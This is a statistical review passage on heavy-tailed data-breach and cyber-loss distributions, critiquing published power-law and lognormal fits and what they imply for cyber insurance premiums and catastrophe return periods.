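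Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. Above a threshold of 70,000 records, they estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. They used a likelihood-ratio test to compare the power law with a stretched exponential, which has one more parameter and a thinner tail, and found that the extra parameter was unnecessary above that threshold. They did not report the same test against a lognormal, which is usually harder to rule out.

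In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) used a Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list that gave sizes for 2,253 US breaches between 2005 and September 2015. They fitted more than 20 curves to the whole range of sizes and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each. The test rejected every curve except the lognormal (p = 0.21). They do not mention refitting simulated data at this stage. If they took their p-values from the standard table, 0.21 is too high, although the rejections of the other curves would stand.

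These two results conflict less than they appear to. Edwards and colleagues rejected a power law for breaches of all sizes, while Maillart and Sornette claimed one only above 70,000 records. Edwards and colleagues describe that earlier power-law tail as indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. For malicious breaches, such as hacking and insider theft, we calculate that the slope of their fit corresponds to a tail index of 0.45 at 70,000 records, 0.66 at 1 million and 1.05 at 100 million, so a single power law fitted to that range could easily have an index of 0.7.

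The data include fewer breaches below 70,000 records than the power law implies. Maillart and Sornette attribute this to missing data, since criminals had compromised millions of home computers and almost none of the resulting small thefts were included. If they are right, the downward bend that favours a lognormal over the whole range partly reflects which breaches people reported. Edwards and colleagues see no obvious reason why unreported breaches should differ in size from reported ones, but they also suggest that large breaches may be more likely to become known.

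In a third analysis, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) combined two databases and kept 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. Such breaches made up less than 10% of events but more than 99% of the records. They applied peaks over threshold to the logarithms of the breach sizes, where a ξ of zero corresponds to a pure power law and a negative ξ to a maximum size. Their best model, fitted to the 50 breaches above about 5.4 million records, had a ξ of −0.78 with a standard error of 0.15. They concluded that the maximum breach size was about 200 million records and would grow by half over the next five years.

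They also found that the tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Without a maximum breach size, the mean would be infinite at either value. The version of their model that stayed constant over time had a tail index of 0.47 and a maximum of 152 million records, which gave an average large breach of 3.1 million records.

None of these analyses deals fully with breaches of unknown size, which made up almost 40% of the events in the combined databases. Wheatley and colleagues left them out. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) instead fills in missing sizes with the median for each type of breach, after removing outliers, and estimates about 1.5 million undisclosed records a year. It presents this as a conservative baseline, but it may be extremely conservative if the tail is heavy, because the mean can then be far larger than the median. In the lognormal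 that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, the median is 3,141 records and the mean is about 680,000, more than 200 times as large.

### The next record breach

In October 2017, Yahoo's parent company announced that a 2013 hack had affected all 3 billion Yahoo accounts, three times the original estimate, according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). AP's *Yahoo says breach affected all 3 billion of its accounts* also describes a separate hack that affected about 500 million people. The larger breach was 15 times the estimated maximum and happened within the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but nobody had disclosed it when they collected their data.

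Their test had found highly significant evidence of a maximum breach size, which they estimated to be close to the largest breaches on record. Such a test can show that recorded breaches become rarer at the largest sizes than a power law implies, but it cannot rule out a kind of event that is missing from the records. The researchers acknowledged this in 2015 and pointed out that Facebook already held data on 1.4 billion users. The size of the largest database that someone could steal would have been a better guide to the maximum than the fitted curve.

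Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, refitted the tail to US data up to September 2017, including a breach of 3 billion records. For hacks since 2014, they compared a plain power law, a power law with a maximum and a lognormal. For the 167 hacks above 25,000 records, the plain power law had a tail index of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.03. It fitted significantly worse than the power law with a maximum, which was statistically indistinguishable from the lognormal. For forecasts, they chose a tail index of 0.35 and a maximum of 10 billion records.

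The table shows what these fits imply for a breach already known to exceed 70,000 records. We calculated the probabilities from the published parameters.

| Fit | Chance of exceeding 100 million records | Chance of exceeding 3 billion records |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette: power law, all breaches | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Edwards and colleagues: lognormal, malicious breaches | 1 in 220 | 1 in 13,000 |
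| Wheatley and colleagues, 2015: power law with a maximum, all breaches | 1 in 52 | none |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2019: power law with a maximum, hacks | 1 in 16 | 1 in 120 |

The first two fits nearly agree at 100 million records, which is close to the largest breaches in their data, but differ by a factor of more than seven at 3 billion. The fits cover different kinds of breach, so not all of the variation in the table comes from the choice of curve.

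Edwards and colleagues estimated a rate of 73 malicious breaches a year. At that rate, their lognormal predicts a breach of more than 3 billion records about once every 1,000 years, or about once every 300 years using the upper end of each of their confidence intervals. Yahoo announced a breach of that size two years after their data ended. This is evidence against extending their curve that far, and they had already noted that breaches above 1 million records deviated from it. But one event, chosen because it was so large, is not enough to establish a power law. The Yahoo breach looks much less surprising under the 2019 fit, partly because the researchers who made that fit already knew about the breach.

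### Whether breaches are getting worse

A rising total is weak evidence of a trend when the tail is heavy. Maillart and Sornette found that the distribution of sizes stayed stable from 2000 to 2008, while the number of breaches rose until July 2006 and then levelled off. Even with a constant number of breaches a year, a tail index of 0.7 makes the cumulative total grow roughly as time to the power 1.4, so doubling the period multiplies the number of records by about 2.6.

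Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either the size or the frequency of breaches. They used their model to check an alarming industry report. After they corrected the size of one breach, the report's figures implied that the number of exposed records had risen by 282% from 2012 to 2013. In their simulations, an increase that large occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons, even though the underlying process had not changed.

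In 2019, Wheatley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for hacks. Their estimate of α, calculated over a moving window of 50 hacks, fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. With 50 events in each window, a fall from 0.65 to 0.35 is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The number of hacks above 10,000 records also grew by 8% a year, and the number above 1 million by 19%. Lost devices, accidental disclosures and insider theft showed no comparable trend.

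The studies tested for different changes. Edwards and colleagues let the median of their lognormal vary over time but kept its spread fixed, so their main model was poorly suited to detect a tail that grew heavier while ordinary breaches stayed the same. They also analysed breaches of at least 500,000 records separately and again found no trend, but only 93 of these were malicious, and those included insider theft, card fraud and hacking. Their data ended in 2015. The later evidence that hacks grew worse is therefore fairly good, although it comes from overlapping data and from a research group whose members had worked on the earlier power-law studies. A change in which breaches companies disclose could also have contributed to the apparent worsening.

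The choice matters for forecasts. The 2019 paper's forecast, made in the second quarter of 2018, was a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the US for the last six months of that year, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The researchers later described the outcome as close to the median, but also gave it as about 4.5 billion records, nine times the median. Both figures lie inside their 90% range, so it is hard to conclude much from the result.

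### From records to dollars

The tail index depends on the unit used to measure severity. Suppose a breach costs a × records^β dollars, where a and β are constants. The cost exceeds c when the number of records exceeds (c/a)^(1/β). If the number of records follows a power law with tail index α, the probability that the cost exceeds c is proportional to c^(−α/β), so the tail index in dollars is α/β. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the tail index in dollars is 1.4, so the mean cost is finite even though the mean number of records is infinite.

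A β below 1 is plausible because large breaches cost less per record. Criminals need a long time to exploit 50 million stolen identities, and companies can cancel cards in the meantime. Wheatley and colleagues report two estimates of β. Jacobs (2014) found 0.76, using breaches of up to about 100,000 records, and Romanosky (2016) found 0.3, using data that included larger ones. The following table applies these two estimates, a fixed cost per record (β = 1) and the example of 0.5 to the tail indices from 2010 and 2019.

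| Tail index in records | β = 1 | β = 0.76 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 2.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

If the tail index in records is 0.70, the mean cost is infinite with Jacobs's estimate of β and finite with Romanosky's. Breaches of the same size vary in cost, by about a factor of five in Jacobs's data. This variation leaves the tail index in dollars unchanged if it does not depend on breach size and has a thinner tail than the costs. Both conclusions about the mean also require β to stay constant into the far tail, and there is reason to doubt that it does.

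*Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) compares Jacobs's formula with the cost of later, much larger breaches. For 1 million records, the formula gives nearly $79 million, but the actual cost was about $39 million. For 50 million records, it gives $1.5 billion, but the actual cost was $350 million. By our calculation, the actual costs imply a β of about 0.56 between those two sizes. With an α of 0.70, the tail index in dollars would be 1.25, which is high enough for a finite mean. But two points are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the survey that produced cost figures for breaches of this size covered only 11 companies.

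The cost formula also affects projected total losses. Edwards and colleagues combined their breach model with a flat cost of $201 per record and projected losses of $8.9 billion to $179 billion over three years. With Jacobs's formula, the range was $3.87 billion to $19.9 billion. The top of the range is nine times as high under the flat rate, even though both projections use the same simulated breaches.

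The tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang collected for dollar losses from cyber incidents are no higher than those for records, though they should be if β is below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds Hill estimates below 0.5. Peters and colleagues show that such estimates vary greatly with the estimator and with how many of the largest losses the analyst removes. Dollar databases also include fraud, outages and other incidents whose cost has little to do with the number of records, so a tail index converted from breach sizes cannot replace one fitted to the losses.

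## Cyber losses in dollars: whether an average exists

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) found no clear-cut relationship between the number of records affected and the size of the loss, which is another reason to estimate the tail from dollar losses. Researchers who have done so report tail indices from 0.09 to 1.61. Much of that range comes from how they fitted the curve, and some from whose losses they studied.

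### How a loss gets a dollar figure

Most of this work uses a commercial database from Advisen, a US company that sells data to insurers. Advisen collects events from news media, regulators, state breach-notification sites and other vendors. Shevchenko and colleagues used a version with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, more than 80% of them at US organisations. Only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, have a loss above zero. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* uses 3,792 of these, because its analysis also needs each company's revenue and number of employees.

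Each figure combines very different kinds of loss. Peters and colleagues list lost business income, stolen assets, legal defence, fines, punitive damages and compensation for pain and suffering, among others. Some amounts are court awards that the company may never pay in full. Figures for losses of $1 billion or more also tend to be rounder and less specific than those for smaller losses, so the least reliable figures have the most influence on the estimated tail.

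Larger losses are probably more likely to have a publicly reported dollar amount, since many of these amounts come from lawsuits and fines. By our calculation, if the chance of an amount being reported doubled with every tenfold rise in the loss, the tail index estimated from the recorded losses would be about 0.3 too low. A true index of 1.2 would then be estimated as about 0.9. We don't know how strong this effect is in Advisen's data.

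### A mean far above most losses

In Shevchenko and colleagues' data, 85% of losses were below $2 million, and the largest 0.5% totaled about as much as all the others. They report a median of $108,000, a 90th percentile of $6.4 million and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times the median.

A wide enough lognormal can produce such a gap and still have a finite mean. These figures match a lognormal that the researchers fitted to the data, with a σ of about 3.18. The plain average of the recorded losses, which we calculated from their figures for each type of incident, is lower, at $10.8 million, but still only about one loss in 20 exceeded it.

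The same lognormal describes the large losses fairly well. We calculated the right-hand column from its median and σ.

| Size of loss | Share of recorded losses above it | Share under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 7.7% |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.20% |

The recorded shares imply a tail index of 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. This steepening favours the lognormal over a power law, but the evidence is limited. Only about eight losses exceeded $1 billion, so the 0.92 could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 1.2.

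### Tail indices below 1

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* reports Hill estimates that are typically below 0.5 for separate incident types and business sectors, at a range of thresholds. It concludes from them that cyber losses have an infinite mean almost regardless of sector or type.

That conclusion would follow if losses above the threshold had a power-law distribution. If they are lognormal, the Hill estimate depends on how many of them the analyst includes. The table shows the estimates we would expect from the lognormal distribution described earlier, which has a finite mean of $16.8 million.

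| Share of losses used, starting from the largest | Expected Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 1.14 |

With 4,667 losses, the last row would be based on only five of them. An analyst with these data would therefore almost always get an index below 1, even though the mean is finite. To get an index below 0.5 from this lognormal, the analyst would have to include at least about 30% of the losses, so values that low suggest either a low threshold or a heavier tail.

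The lowest published index values come from an even lower threshold. Peters and colleagues report maximum likelihood estimates between 0.09 and 0.38, but they fitted each power law to all the losses in a sector, starting from the smallest. In the information sector, the smallest loss was $1 and the index was 0.09. That fit implies that one loss in ten exceeds about $130 billion, but the largest recorded loss in the sector was $5 billion, so an index estimated this way does not describe the tail.

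### Separate curves for separate incidents

Losses in a database that mixes frauds, software failures and privacy lawsuits may not follow any simple curve. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* pooled all losses and tried seven curves, including the exponential, the lognormal and the generalised Pareto. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected all seven.

The results were different when they tested 14 types of incident separately. At the 5% level, the lognormal passed the test for 11 types and the generalised Pareto for 10. Both passed for eight types, so the test could not distinguish between them there. The exponential passed only for a leftover category of 16 losses. For malicious data breaches, with 719 losses, only the lognormal passed. No curve passed for unauthorised contact or disclosure, the largest category, with 1,417 losses. Curves pass more easily when samples are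 small, but for most types these data are compatible with a finite mean, despite the low Hill estimates.

Chong, Linders and colleagues (2023), in *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance*, used Advisen data up to September 2018. Of 84,373 US events, 3,978 had a known loss. They divided these into privacy violations, data breaches, fraud and extortion, and IT errors, and fitted exponential, lognormal, gamma and Weibull curves to each group. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The lognormal scored best in all four groups, and the exponential scored worst by a wide margin.

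Chong and colleagues compared four candidate distributions that all have finite means and did not try a power law, so their comparison could not have found an infinite mean. The fitted tails are still heavy by ordinary standards, with σ between 2.9 and 3.4, which puts the means at about 60 to 290 times the medians.

Pooling seems to explain little of the disagreement. In the fits by Chong and colleagues, the variance of the logarithm of the loss is between 8 and 11 within each group. We calculate that mixing the groups could add at most 1.7, because their medians are too close together to add more. The choice of candidate curves matters more. Analysts who considered only curves with finite means found a finite mean in Advisen's data, and analysts who estimated a power-law index mostly found an infinite one.

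### Complaints to the French police

The answer is different for victims who complained to the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban France. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analyses 208,037 complaints made between July 2015 and April 2019. Victims reported a loss above zero in 60,985 of them, with a median of €522 and a maximum of €8.07 million. Most complaints came from individuals, and most of the losses above €500 were due to fraud. The researchers checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand and found that officers had sometimes left out the decimal point, turning €500.00 into €50,000.

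They fitted a single curve to the whole range of losses, with a lognormal for ordinary losses, a generalised Pareto for the largest and an exponential bridging the two. Their algorithm adjusts the body and the tail in turn until the curve fits the data as closely as possible, so the analyst doesn't have to choose where the tail starts. It set that threshold at about €10,000 and dropped the exponential. The tail index was 1.24, with a 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26. They concluded that the mean is finite, a necessary condition for insuring the risk.

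That range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the method. Above the same threshold, maximum likelihood gives an index of about 1.02 and the Hill estimator gives about 1.04, and both intervals include 1. The combined curve also has a 99.5th percentile of 13 times the mean, while the recorded value is 25 times the mean.

Estimates at higher thresholds make a better case for a finite mean. Dacorogna and colleagues also applied several standard methods that choose their own thresholds:

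| Threshold, as a percentile of losses | Tail index |
|---|---|
| 97.4 | 1.15 |
| 97.5 | 1.17 |
| 99.45 | 1.37 |
| 99.6 | 1.47 |
| 99.77 | 1.61 |

About 140 losses lie above the highest threshold, so we calculate a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 1.9 for the tail index. The index also rises with the threshold, as it would under a lognormal. The mean of these losses is therefore probably finite. But this is weak evidence about company losses, because a fraudster can take only what a household owns or can borrow, while a company can also lose its customers and face thousands of lawsuits.

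### What the choice does to a premium

Peters and colleagues measured how much the estimated tail changes the price of insurance. They imagined a risk-averse company with $1 billion of wealth that buys a one-year policy covering each cyber loss up to $100 million. The premium is the most the company could pay without being worse off than if it had no policy. They simulated the number of losses with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, and repeated the calculation for the five sectors with the most recorded losses.

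They varied only how they estimated the tail. Because the largest records may be wrong, they used a version of the Hill estimator that ignores them, dropping up to 20 of the largest losses in each sector. They also varied the threshold.

| Sector | Largest fall in the premium after trimming |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% |
| Administrative and support services | 93% |
| Information | 99.3% |
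| Professional, scientific and technical services | 99.5% |
| Public administration | 99.6% |

A premium of $1 million would fall to $140,000 in finance and to $4,000 in public administration. In finance and administrative services, the estimated tail index rose above 1 as soon as the researchers dropped any losses. In the other three sectors, the tail stayed heavy and the estimates were unstable as the settings changed.

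If losses follow an exact power law, the trimmed estimator has no systematic bias, so trimming should not consistently raise or lower the premium. The large falls suggest that the largest recorded losses are wrong or that losses don't follow a power law, although some of the change must be sampling error because each estimate used at most a few dozen losses. The study doesn't establish which premium is right. If the largest losses are real, an insurer that trims them when setting its premium charges far too little.

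Results can also reverse when the estimated tail index crosses 1. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, the index depends on the year and the company's features. To cover extortion at a large US financial company, the insurer at first needed about 1,100 times its customer's wealth. Three years later it needed only a fraction of the customer's wealth, because the fitted index had risen above 1. For malicious breaches, where the index was below 1, it needed nearly 500 million times the customer's wealth, but this figure is hard to interpret because the policy again limited each payout to $100 million.

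### When pooling makes things worse

The earlier example of two insurers showed that sharing losses can increase risk when the tail index is below 1. The same reasoning applies to one insurer that covers n independent losses with the same power-law tail. The average loss per policy exceeds some very large amount x mainly when one of the n losses exceeds n times x, so

P(average > x) ≈ n × S(nx) = n^(1−α) × S(x).

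With 100 policies and a tail index of 1.5, the average loss is a tenth as likely to exceed x as a single loss is. If the index is 1, pooling makes no difference. If it is 0.7, the average loss is four times as likely to exceed x as a single loss is, so the insurer needs more capital per policy than if it had sold only one.

Peters and colleagues found this effect when they simulated a portfolio with equal shares in the same five sectors. They divided an extreme quantile of the portfolio's loss by the average of the same quantile for the separate sectors. A ratio below 1 would mean pooling reduces risk. The ratios were between 1.55 and 1.87 for quarterly losses and between 1.27 and 1.42 for yearly losses. The quarterly ratios are about three or four standard errors above 1, but most of the yearly ratios are less than two standard errors above it. The ratios are not independent evidence of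 an infinite mean, because Peters and colleagues simulated the losses from the heavy tails they had already fitted.

They also tried four ways of estimating the correlation between sectors. Switching between them changed the portfolio's quarterly premiums by about 8% and its yearly premiums by less than 5%. The treatment of the largest losses mattered much more, changing some premiums by a factor of more than 100.

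### What a policy limit removes

An insurer that limits its payouts can sometimes ignore the tail. The table shows the expected payout per incident, which we calculated for the three matched curves from the earlier example. All three have a 90th percentile of $10 million.

| Limit per incident | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.9 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million |
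| $10 million | $3.9 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 million | $4.3 million | $4.4 million | $5.8 million |
| $1 billion | $4.3 million | $5.0 million | $12.4 million |

With a $10 million limit, the lognormal and the power law give almost the same payout, although the power law has an infinite mean. The exponential gives a higher payout only because it fits ordinary losses badly. Even with a $100 million limit, the power law's payout is only about 30% higher than the lognormal's.

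The limit also makes the average payout predictable again when many incidents are pooled. Under the power law, the average payout over 100 independent incidents would typically be within about $300,000 of the expected $2.5 million.

This is consistent with the premium study, where prices varied enormously despite a $100 million limit. Our three curves agree at the 90th percentile, and two of them also agree at the median, whereas Peters and colleagues changed the probability of losses below the limit when they changed the tail index. Their premiums also reflect what cover is worth to a risk-averse buyer, who still bears any loss above the limit. An insurer can disregard the shape of the tail above its limit, but it still needs a curve that fits losses below the limit well.

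The policyholder, its customers and creditors, or taxpayers have to bear the part of a loss above the insurer's limit. With a $10 million limit, this excess averages about $0.4 million per incident under the exponential, $2.5 million under the lognormal and infinity under the power law. If no loss can exceed $1 trillion, the power law's figure is about $100 million. The insurer can price its share from ordinary claims data, but calculating the average excess requires assuming a curve and, if the curve is a power law with an index of 1 or less, a maximum loss. A limit on each claim also doesn't protect an insurer from a single event that triggers thousands of claims at once.

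## Cyber catastrophes: extrapolating from insurance claims

A cyber catastrophe is a single event that causes very large losses across many organisations, such as a worm that spreads between companies or a faulty update to widely used software. Only about six happened in the past decade, which is too few to fit a tail.

Henderson and colleagues tried to get around this by studying smaller events of the same kind. They call an event with several victims a "cyber cat" if it costs the economy at least $1 billion and a "cyber kitten" if it costs less, and they assume that both follow the same distribution. They can then use the many small events to estimate how quickly probability falls with size, and extend the fitted curve to estimate the frequency of catastrophes larger than any on record. They compare this to using a power law to estimate how often a magnitude 8 earthquake would strike a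 region that has never recorded one.

CyberCube, a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers, instead takes past attacks that cost insurers little, such as SolarWinds and WannaCry, and changes some details to make the outcome worse. This shows how a large loss could happen, but not how often to expect one.

### From claims to events

Henderson and colleagues started with cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that included written descriptions. Google's language model Gemini labelled each claim as either a one-off or part of a wider event, and named the event. Dropping events with a single victim left more than 150 events and over 5,000 claims. Four of the events were catastrophes: the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer software MOVEit, the 2024 attacks on the payments company Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK, and the faulty CrowdStrike update the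 same year.

The researchers checked 600 labels by hand. Of the 300 claims assigned to wider events, four were mislabelled, including two from other attacks that the model had confused with Change Healthcare. None of the 300 claims labelled as one-offs was wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. Missed claims matter most for the smallest events, because an event with two victims disappears from the data if the model misses one of them.

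The claims were not a usable measure of economic losses, because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit, and many open claims had only placeholder amounts. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event by the number of organisations that filed a claim, and gave more weight to years with fewer claims overall. By this measure, three of the four catastrophes ranked first, second and third, and the fourth, CDK, ranked seventh.

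### A plausible power law and two plausible rivals

Henderson and colleagues used the procedure from Clauset and colleagues to estimate a density exponent of 1.74, which is a tail index of 0.74. The p-value was 0.524, so the power law is plausible. With this tail index, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare (10^0.74). The paper prints the relative frequency as 10^−1.74 ≈ 0.183, but 10^−1.74 is 0.018. The exponent should be −0.74, which gives about 0.18, so the error does not affect the result.

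They also resampled the events 10,000 times and compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law that has a cut-off. The average normalised log-likelihood ratio was −0.638 for the lognormal and −0.341 for the cut-off, where a negative value favours the alternative. The first ratio would have to be about −2 or lower to be significant at the 5% level, so chance could easily explain the lognormal's advantage. The second ratio's negative sign is little evidence for a cut-off, because a pure power law is a special case of one with a cut-off and can never fit better.

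Henderson and colleagues continued with the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the data do not support that curve over the two milder ones.

### Return periods and their spread

They extended each of the 10,000 fitted power laws to multiples of MOVEit, the largest event in their data. We calculated the last column of the table from their figure of 4.2 years, using the central tail index of 0.74.

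| Size, as a multiple of MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Return period under the central fit (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 40.2 | 23 |
| 100 | 205.9 | 621.0 | 127 |
| 250 | 474.1 | 1,904.4 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 906.1 | 4,486.4 | 697 |

A return period can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the average means that a few very long return periods pull the average well above what a typical fit gives. If the 10,000 return periods for an event 100 times as large as MOVEit followed a lognormal with the reported average and spread, half of them would be below about 65 years. The chance of such an event within a decade is about 5% if the return period is 206 years, 8% if it is 127 and 14% if it is 65.

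Averaging return periods also understates the risk. Suppose two equally credible fits give return periods of 20 and 400 years. The return periods average 210 years, but the annual probabilities, 5% and 0.25%, average 2.6%, or one event every 38 years. An insurer cares about the probability, so the 206-year figure is not the worst case Henderson and colleagues intended it to be.

The average return period of 906 years reported for 1,000 times MOVEit is also too low to be consistent with the other averages. Fits with thin tails give the longest return periods and dominate the average more as size increases, so the power at which the average grows with size cannot fall. Yet it drops from 0.91 between 100 and 250 times MOVEit to 0.47 between 250 and 1,000 times. If all the averages come from the same fits, we calculate that the figure for 1,000 times should be at least 1,670 years. The figure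 for 500 times would have to be at least 890 years, so the reported 906 may belong to that multiple instead.

### What the tail does to the average loss

A tail index of 0.74 implies an infinite mean, so the expected annual loss depends on the largest loss the analyst allows. The reported averages rise faster than the central fit, which implies that the index varied between resamples. We estimate its standard deviation at roughly 0.15, so the mean is infinite in most of the fits but probably not all.

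Henderson and colleagues valued MOVEit at $2 billion for the extrapolation. We calculated the next table on that basis. Every row assumes one event of at least $2 billion every 4.2 years, and the last two rows add an exponential cut-off to the same power law.

| Curve above $2 billion | Return period of a $200 billion loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, losses capped at $2 trillion | 127 years | $9.7 billion |
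| Power law, losses capped at $200 billion | 127 years | $4.7 billion |
| Power law with a cut-off scale of $200 billion | 960 years | $3.0 billion |
| Power law with a cut-off scale of $20 billion | 28 million years | $1.4 billion |

It is hard to choose between these curves using the claims, because the largest loss in the data is only $2 billion and the curves differ mainly above that. Yet the expected annual loss varies by a factor of seven depending on the curve, and a $200 billion loss this century ranges from a serious possibility to effectively impossible.

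### From victims to dollars

The dollar figures also depend on the assumption that an event with 100 times as many victims costs 100 times as much. If the loss instead grows as the number of victims to the power β, the tail index in dollars is 0.74/β, by the same reasoning as for breach records. If β is 0.5, the index is 1.48, the mean is finite, and an event with 100 times MOVEit's victims costs $20 billion. If β is 1.2, because the largest events also hit larger companies, the index is 0.62 and the same event costs about $500 billion.

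The four catastrophes don't help to estimate β. MOVEit had the most victims, but *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) valued it at $1 billion and CrowdStrike, which had the third most, at $1.7 billion.

The size of the MOVEit loss is uncertain. Published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165 each. Johansmeyer rejects them because they imply that Wilton Re, a small reinsurer, lost $198 million, nearly 80% of its annual life and health premiums. The insurers he interviewed put the insured loss at about $700 million and agreed that the economic loss was below $1 billion. His argument is persuasive, though it relies on private conversations. If MOVEit did cost $9.9 billion, an event 100 times as large would cost about $1 trillion instead of $200 billion.

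The victims are also customers of one insurer, whose mix of companies may differ from the wider economy. The number of customers also limits how large an event can be. If more than 1% of them filed a claim over MOVEit, no event in that portfolio could have 100 times as many claimants. The economy has a similar limit, since no event can hit more organisations than use the affected software. Wheatley and colleagues made a related point in 2019, arguing that analysts need data on exposure as well as claims statistics.

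### Twenty-four catastrophes since 1998

Johansmeyer's longer record allows a partial check. It lists 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that each had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The losses total about $356 billion, 82% of it from 1998 to 2004.

We compared the list with the central fit, again with MOVEit at $2 billion.

| Period | Events of at least $2 billion: listed | Expected | Events of at least $20 billion: listed | Expected |
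|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 13 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2005–2024 | 5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The fit matches the first seven years very badly and the last 20 well, but the good match depends on the loss assigned to MOVEit. With Johansmeyer's figure of $1 billion, the fit would predict 4.8 events of at least $1 billion since 2005 and 0.9 of at least $10 billion, whereas his list has nine and three, respectively. Henderson and colleagues noticed that their curve seemed to predict too few large events, and pointed to the concentration of losses before 2005.

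Johansmeyer attributes that concentration to improved defences, but exaggerated estimates of the early losses could also explain it. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles ranking the worst viruses in history, and he acknowledges their weaknesses. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billions", and he chose $1 billion. The three largest losses, from the SoBig, MyDoom and Klez worms, make up just over half of the total. For each, he chose a high estimate that agreed with figures from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

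If the early figures are even roughly right, they are evidence against the mildest curve. With a cut-off scale of $20 billion, a loss of $73 billion would happen about once in 10,000 years, but the list includes two losses of about that size within a year of each other.

We also applied the Hill estimator to the list, which gave a tail index of 0.50 (standard error 0.10) for all 24 events, 0.57 (0.14) for the 17 above $2 billion, and 1.03 (0.33) for the ten above $10 billion. The first estimate is more than two standard errors below 0.74, while the other two are compatible with it. The estimate rises with the threshold, as it would if losses were lognormal. This check is not fully independent, because Henderson and colleagues took their four catastrophes from Johansmeyer's list and credit him with substantially refining their paper's argument.

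Five years of claims would be a poor guide to the next 200 if there were a change as large as the one after 2004, and a change in the opposite direction is possible. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that in 2019, as rented ransomware spread rapidly among criminals, US cyber insurers' claims as a share of premiums rose by an average of 30 percentage points before insurers could adjust their prices. It warns that AI models able to find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could cause a similar jump, although defenders can use them too. If catastrophes became three times as frequent and their sizes stayed the same, the 206-year return period would fall to 69 years.

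### Whether such losses are insurable

Henderson and colleagues conclude that a $200 billion loss would be massive but would not cripple the global insurance market. They note that five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, and two of those cost more than $200 billion. Cyber losses of that size should be much rarer.

They also think their own curve is too pessimistic, because people react to an attack and limit its spread. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies not yet affected switched off their computers. Similarly, a review of 61 Covid models found that the less accurate ones tended to leave out changes in behaviour. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) adds that cyber damage is easier to reverse than hurricane damage, which can require physical repairs in tens of thousands of places. InsuranceERM's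 *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, an article sponsored by CyberCube, reports that security specialists resolved most potential catastrophes at little cost to insurers. NotPetya was the only one that cost them at least 10% of premiums.

These are good reasons to expect a cut-off, but none of them shows where it lies. Companies had time to switch off their computers during NotPetya, but they would have much less time if a faulty update reached every customer within minutes. Backups also don't help with data that thieves have already copied.

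Another weakness of the comparison with natural disasters is that those totals are economic losses, and insurers paid only part of them. Insurers should expect about $171 billion in catastrophe claims in an average year, according to Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* (2026). A fully insured $200 billion cyber event would exceed that. It would also equal nearly 13 years of cyber premiums at the 2025 level, which Howden Re's *Into the Cyberverse* (2025) estimates at $15.85 billion.

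Insurance would cover only a small part of such a loss. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter modelled a 1-in-200-year loss to cyber insurers of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion (Carrier Management, 2023). This is 8% to 17% of $200 billion, and one to two years of premiums. The insurance industry as a whole could probably pay that, mainly because the victims would bear most of the loss.

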